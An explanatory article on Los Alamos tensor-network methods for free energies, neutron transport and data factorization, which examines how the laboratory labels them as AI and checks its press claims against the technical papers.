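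The calculation still has numerical error, although Alexandrov and Petsev describe it as free of sampling error. Different starting pivots typically change the pressure by 2 to 4 megapascals, and by up to 9. Alexandrov and Petsev average three runs because neither a higher rank nor more sweeps reliably reduced this scatter. Evaluating the correction integrals at a finite set of evenly spread points adds an error of about 0.2% to the bubble term and 1 to 2% to some smaller terms.

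TT-SCHA applies to one crystal structure at a time, well below its melting point. It does not cover phase transitions, melting, or defects that strongly displace the surrounding atoms. It has been tested only on two embedded-atom potentials, and the argument for a low rank does not extend to other kinds. Of the three potentials in the 2025 study, only the one for copper has a suitable form, because the neural network for argon and the angle-dependent potential for tin do not separate into pair energies and simple densities. Like the 2025 method, TT-SCHA treats atoms as classical particles.

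### Integral decimation

Grimm and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder published a different method for computing free energies, called integral decimation, in *Quantum* in April 2026. Like the direct method, it represents the whole Boltzmann factor as a chain of matrices, but it doesn't search for pivots.

The energy is a sum of interactions, so the Boltzmann factor is a product of one factor per interaction. The method starts with a train that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies it by these factors one at a time. A factor such as exp(−V(x, y)/kT) depends on only two variables and is easy to decompose. Each multiplication raises the rank, so the program then compresses the train with the singular value decomposition. Because the method builds the function from known parts, it can't miss a peak by sampling in the wrong place, as TT-cross can. But it requires a formula for each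 interaction, while TT-cross needs only the values of the function.

Grimm and colleagues tested the method on a row of 20 rotating magnets. Each magnet interacts only with its neighbors, and the interaction energy is lowest when neighbors are twisted slightly relative to each other. The computed free energy and entropy were indistinguishable from the results of an established, numerically exact method that integrates over one magnet at a time. A single row is the ideal case for a tensor train, because only one interaction crosses each link.

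Two-dimensional lattices are much harder. Grimm and Eaves (2026), in *Stochastic Path Compression for Spectral Tensor Networks on Cyclic Graphs*, found that a single chain of tensors could represent a lattice of magnets no larger than 3-by-3 in less than a terabyte of memory. They therefore used a network with the same shape as the lattice, in which each tensor is linked to its neighbors. Such a network contains loops, and there is no known efficient way to compress it with a guaranteed limit on the error. Their program compresses the links along random closed paths, favoring those with high ranks. They used it to calculate the free energy of a 16-by-16 lattice, and they could check the result for an 11-by-11 lattice against an exact solution.

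A 16-by-16 lattice has 256 magnets, the same as the number of atoms in the 2025 copper and argon calculations. But each magnet has only one angle and at most four neighbors, while an atom has three coordinates and, in the NiAl potential, interacts directly with 88 others.

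## 2021 to 2026: Presenting tensor methods as artificial intelligence

In 2014, when Boian Alexandrov and Vesselinov separated the influences on water levels in wells, they called their method model-free data analysis. The title of the group's 2016 paper on the spread of contaminants described a related method as machine learning, and a 2018 title on chemical mixing used the term unsupervised machine learning. In March 2021, Los Alamos National Laboratory presented SmartTensors as "an artificial-intelligence tool". The laboratory later used the AI label for its neutron transport solver and for THOR, although these programs solve equations and compute integrals and do not look for patterns in data.

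### SmartTensors and the 2021 award

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program works out its results from data instead of following rules written for each case. In supervised learning, the data include the right answers, such as the family of each malicious file. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without such answers. NMFk recovers sources from a table of measurements in this way, so "unsupervised machine learning" describes it accurately.

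In the 2021 announcement, Alexandrov said that the software finds features "without any preconceived hypothesis". The laboratory said that, given a database of faces, SmartTensors could pick out noses, eyes and mouths "without human guidance". Nobody tells the program what a nose looks like, but the researchers do assume that the features combine by addition and that none of them is negative, and they decide how stable a solution has to be. These assumptions can be wrong, as when a signal from one source reaches two wells on different days and looks like two sources.

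Vesselinov said in the same announcement that finding the optimal number of features lets researchers reduce the data while "being sure you're not leaving out significant parts". The simulations of cancer mutations do not support that much confidence, because a related program gave very stable answers that left out real signatures.

SmartTensors won an R&D 100 award later that year. Its entry in R&D World's list of winners, *SmartTensors AI Platform*, is in the IT/Electrical category and describes the software as a "scalable, unsupervised machine learning software suite". *R&D 100 winner of the day* (Hall, 2022) uses almost the same words. This description is more precise than "artificial-intelligence tool", although the product's name contains "AI". Neither page reports a test of the software, so the award adds no evidence about how well it works.

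Some later descriptions are less accurate. Los Alamos National Laboratory advertises "a powerful AI forecasting suite using neural networks" on its download page, but most of the packages there factor matrices or tensors, which doesn't require a neural network. The phrase has some basis, because the group uses neural networks in its work on language models and one package protects such networks against manipulated inputs. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know how NMFk works. Vesselinov's *SmartTensors* more accurately describes a machine-learning framework that uses "nonnegative matrix and tensor decomposition algorithms" and can be combined with neural-network libraries such as PyTorch.

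### The same label for solvers

In May 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that its neutron transport solver worked "with artificial intelligence methods", explaining that the approach "uses data science and machine learning (an application of artificial intelligence)". In the technical paper, Truong and colleagues referred instead to "new mathematical methods". Their introduction mentions machine learning as another field in which tensor networks have succeeded.

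The solver has no data set in which to find patterns. It starts from the transport equation and improves a guess step by step. PARTISN, the conventional code, does the same, and the laboratory does not call it AI. The new solver differs mainly in storing the flux and the equation in compressed form.

In its September 2025 announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory added "AI" to the program's name, calling it "THOR AI" throughout. It also described Alexandrov as a "senior AI scientist", whereas the 2024 announcement had called him the project's "senior scientist". In the paper itself, Truong and colleagues used neither "THOR" nor "AI", and they mentioned machine learning only in connection with interatomic potentials.

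| Work | Laboratory's announcement | Technical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent features | "artificial-intelligence tool" (2021) | Unsupervised machine learning (2018) |
| Neutron transport | "artificial intelligence methods" (2024) | "new mathematical methods" (2023) |
| Crystals | "THOR AI framework" (2025) | "novel tensor network approach" (2025) |

The 2025 announcement also states that a custom variant of the method "identifies the important crystal symmetries", which makes it sound as if the program discovered them. The researchers already knew each crystal's symmetries and used them to decide which energies to calculate.

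### Does the crystal calculation involve learning?

THOR's method is based on TT-cross, an algorithm that is arguably a form of machine learning. It chooses its own samples and produces a compact model that estimates all the other entries, which is similar to training a neural network on selected examples. Grimm and colleagues, who developed a competing method, call tensor cross interpolation "a data-driven approach". Physicists have published papers on "learning" Feynman diagrams and quantum functions with it, and one set of lecture notes classifies it as active learning.

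Tensor networks can also perform some of the same tasks as neural networks. Kileel's *Tensor Networks in Scientific Machine Learning* outlines a University of Texas project to develop them as a more scalable alternative for representing high-dimensional data and functions. He writes of "training" the tensor networks, but plans to do this mainly with randomized numerical linear algebra.

However, ordinary numerical integration also builds a model from a few values. Simpson's rule, for example, draws a parabola through three values of a function and calculates the area under it. For exp(−x) between 0 and 1, it gives 0.6323, and the exact answer is 0.6321. The parabola is a compact model that estimates the function at every other point, but people don't usually call Simpson's rule AI. If TT-cross counts as learning, it must be because it chooses its samples adaptively.

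The argument from adaptive sampling applies to the group's general integration method of 2023 but not to THOR's best-known result, the 2025 crystal calculation, because the researchers specified all the pivots for that calculation in advance.

The argon test used machine learning for the interatomic potential. Truong and colleagues used 80% of their 425 quantum-mechanical calculations to train a neural network, 10% to monitor the training and 10% to test the result. The network then estimated the energies of arrangements that were not in its training data, and these estimates could be wrong. The integration has no training or test set. For a given potential, the integral has a definite value, which the program approximates. For copper and tin, the team applied the same integration method to conventional potentials, which are formulas with a few fitted parameters.

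SmartTensors is therefore machine learning, and can fairly be called AI in the broad sense that includes all machine learning. The THOR crystal calculation is numerical integration, which the team applied to an AI-built potential in one of three tests. General TT-cross is a borderline case that is arguably machine learning. But "AI framework" suggests a trained model to most readers, and the integration itself doesn't use one.

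The distinction matters when judging whether a result is reliable. A trained model may be unreliable on cases unlike its training data, whereas the accuracy of the crystal integral depends on whether the rank is high enough and how well the potential describes the material. Looking for gaps in the training data would not explain why the direct method's pressure for nickel aluminide was 6 to 7% too low. Alexandrov and Petsev don't call their 2026 replacement AI, and they stress that it computes its averages "deterministically", without random sampling.

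### What the methods offer a national laboratory

The case for funding this research does not depend on calling it artificial intelligence. Simulations and instruments at Los Alamos produce large amounts of data without known answers. Hall's article on the award shows features that Alexandrov's team extracted from a simulated asteroid impact in deep water. Nobody can label such data in advance, because the purpose of the analysis is to find out which processes matter. NMFk needs no labels, and experts can often check the features it extracts. For example, a hydrologist can compare a recovered source with the known chemistry of a spill, which is much easier than interpreting the weights of a neural network.

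The solvers have a different advantage, in that they start from the equation and need no earlier simulations. Scientists often use trained AI models in place of simulations, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that such models "can run significantly faster than conventional physics-based simulations". But researchers usually have to run many simulations to train a model, and it may be unreliable under conditions that these did not cover. With a tensor solver, if the rank stays low, researchers can also raise it and see whether the answer changes. A trained model is more convenient when someone needs thousands of similar answers, or when the tensor ranks grow too large, as they did for reactors with several materials.

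No single program offers all of these benefits. SmartTensors provides interpretable features, while THOR provides direct calculation. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Stay Informed About the SmartTensors AI Platform* blurs this difference by introducing SmartTensors as a tool for uncovering hidden patterns and then listing the neutron transport solver among its news.

### Tensor methods in federal AI programs

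Los Alamos National Laboratory counts SmartTensors as part of its AI work. In a list of AI projects that was online in April 2025, the laboratory called it an "unsupervised Artificial Intelligence methodology". In December 2025 it offered the software to companies through a federal notice (SAM Daily, *Technology Licensing Opportunity*, 2025). The notice describes SmartTensors as using unsupervised machine learning and suggests applications from medicine to national security. It has a document number from 2021, so the laboratory probably reused an older description.

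The laboratory's website lists the 2025 THOR announcement under "Super Intelligence", a heading it also uses for other AI news, but this does not show whether an AI program pays for the work. The 2025 study acknowledges funding from the laboratory's internal research fund, which supports many fields.

The main text of the Department of Energy's October 2025 strategy does not mention tensor methods. Its example from Los Alamos is a partnership with OpenAI to install reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer for national security research. The strategy does credit the department's support for applied mathematics since the 1960s with helping to lay the foundations for AI. Tensor factorization fits that description well, but contributing to AI does not necessarily make it a form of AI.

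The Department of Energy's current AI priorities appear to lie outside tensor methods. The department leads the Genesis Mission, a national program to combine AI, supercomputers and scientific instruments. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026) lists the projects that the laboratory will lead, including a foundation model for fractures in the Earth's crust, reinforcement learning for writing scientific code, and an AI system for nuclear fuel qualification. None of the seven titles mentions tensors, although some of the projects may still use tensor methods, and Los Alamos is a partner in 19 others.

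Sandia National Laboratories, another Department of Energy laboratory in New Mexico, describes similar mathematics much more plainly. *Dense Tensors* (2025), part of the documentation for Sandia's pyttb software, introduces tensors as extensions of multidimensional arrays "with additional operations defined on them". It then explains how to create, reshape and add them, with no reference to AI. The software also includes CP-APR, the algorithm for count data that Los Alamos distributes in its SmartTensors AI suite.

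A manual naturally sounds more sober than a press release, but a Sandia research talk from July 2021, four months after the SmartTensors announcement, also used modest language. In *Tensors for Statistical Analyses of Scientific Data*, Kolla (2021) presented tensor decompositions as tools for analyzing turbulent combustion simulations. The two examples, data compression and rare-event detection, are both on the Los Alamos list of uses for SmartTensors. Kolla's outline includes the word "learning" next to "statistical analyses". The two laboratories therefore use overlapping methods for overlapping purposes, and the AI label is partly a choice about presentation.

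### Checking the public claims

The headline of the 2025 announcement was that the framework "cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge". The challenge is the configurational integral, which is more than a century old. The 2025 method applies only to crystals of identical atoms whose positions are known in advance, so it does not solve the integral for liquids, glasses or most alloys. Physicists could also calculate the free energy of a crystal long before 2025, by approximations such as cell theory or by thermodynamic integration. The team showed that a very simple tensor approximation works well for some crystals.

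Truong said in the announcement that the method "replaces century-old simulations and approximations". The simulations are less than a century old. Researchers at Los Alamos published the standard Monte Carlo method for such problems in 1953, and molecular dynamics (MD) followed a few years later. The new method has not replaced simulation either, since the team used MD to prepare the tin crystals and check all its results.

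The announcement also described the result as "a first-principles calculation". In materials science, this usually means a calculation that starts from quantum mechanics and uses no parameters fitted to experiments. Of the three potentials, only the one for argon comes close to meeting that definition. Truong and colleagues also use the phrase "from first principles" in the paper, apparently to mean that they start from the definition of the integral. That fairly describes their starting point, but they then replace the Boltzmann factor with an approximation of rank 1 or 2.

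The claim that the method works "without loss of accuracy" is the least defensible. Rank 1 omits how neighboring atoms affect one another's motion, and for argon it was visibly less accurate than rank 2. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the method reproduced the energies, pressures and phase boundary in the three tests about as closely as the published graphs can show. The 2026 alloy results confirm that the method is not this accurate for every crystal.

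The 2024 announcement has a similar problem. In it, Alexandrov said that "efficiency, speed, memory and accuracy all favor the new approach" to neutron transport. But in the main test, the team measured accuracy as the difference from PARTISN's answer. This comparison can show that the new solver is nearly as accurate as PARTISN, but not that it is more accurate.

The speed claims are better founded, and "more than 400 times faster" fits the paper's timings for tin. But the announcement also compares "seconds", probably for one pressure and temperature, with "thousands of hours" for the whole phase diagram. Taken literally, that comparison would imply a speed-up of about 900,000 times (10 seconds against 2,560 hours). The 2,560 hours are also core hours, so a computer with 64 cores could do the same simulations in 40 hours.

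### The coverage of March 2026

The University of New Mexico published its version of the story on 16 September 2025, one day after Los Alamos. On 12 October, SciTechDaily ran a lightly rewritten copy, credited to the university, with the headline "AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem". In the first sentence, SciTechDaily changed the description of the framework from one that "addresses a longstanding challenge" to one that "solves a major problem", but it kept the reference to the journal article and its date.

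In March 2026 news sites presented the work as new again. On 19 March, for example, Machine Herald (2026) published an article under the byline of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. It reported that the team "has now demonstrated a fundamentally different approach", although the preprint had appeared almost ten months earlier and the laboratory's announcement six months earlier. The framework, the comparison with simulations and the factor of 400 all dated from 2025.

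The article also made the contrast with older methods more extreme. Los Alamos National Laboratory had written in its 2025 announcement that simulations often take weeks of supercomputer time. Machine Herald wrote that they often take weeks "for a single material under a single set of conditions". The simulations in the 2025 study were far less demanding, using 2,560 core hours to cover two crystal structures of tin at many pressures and temperatures.
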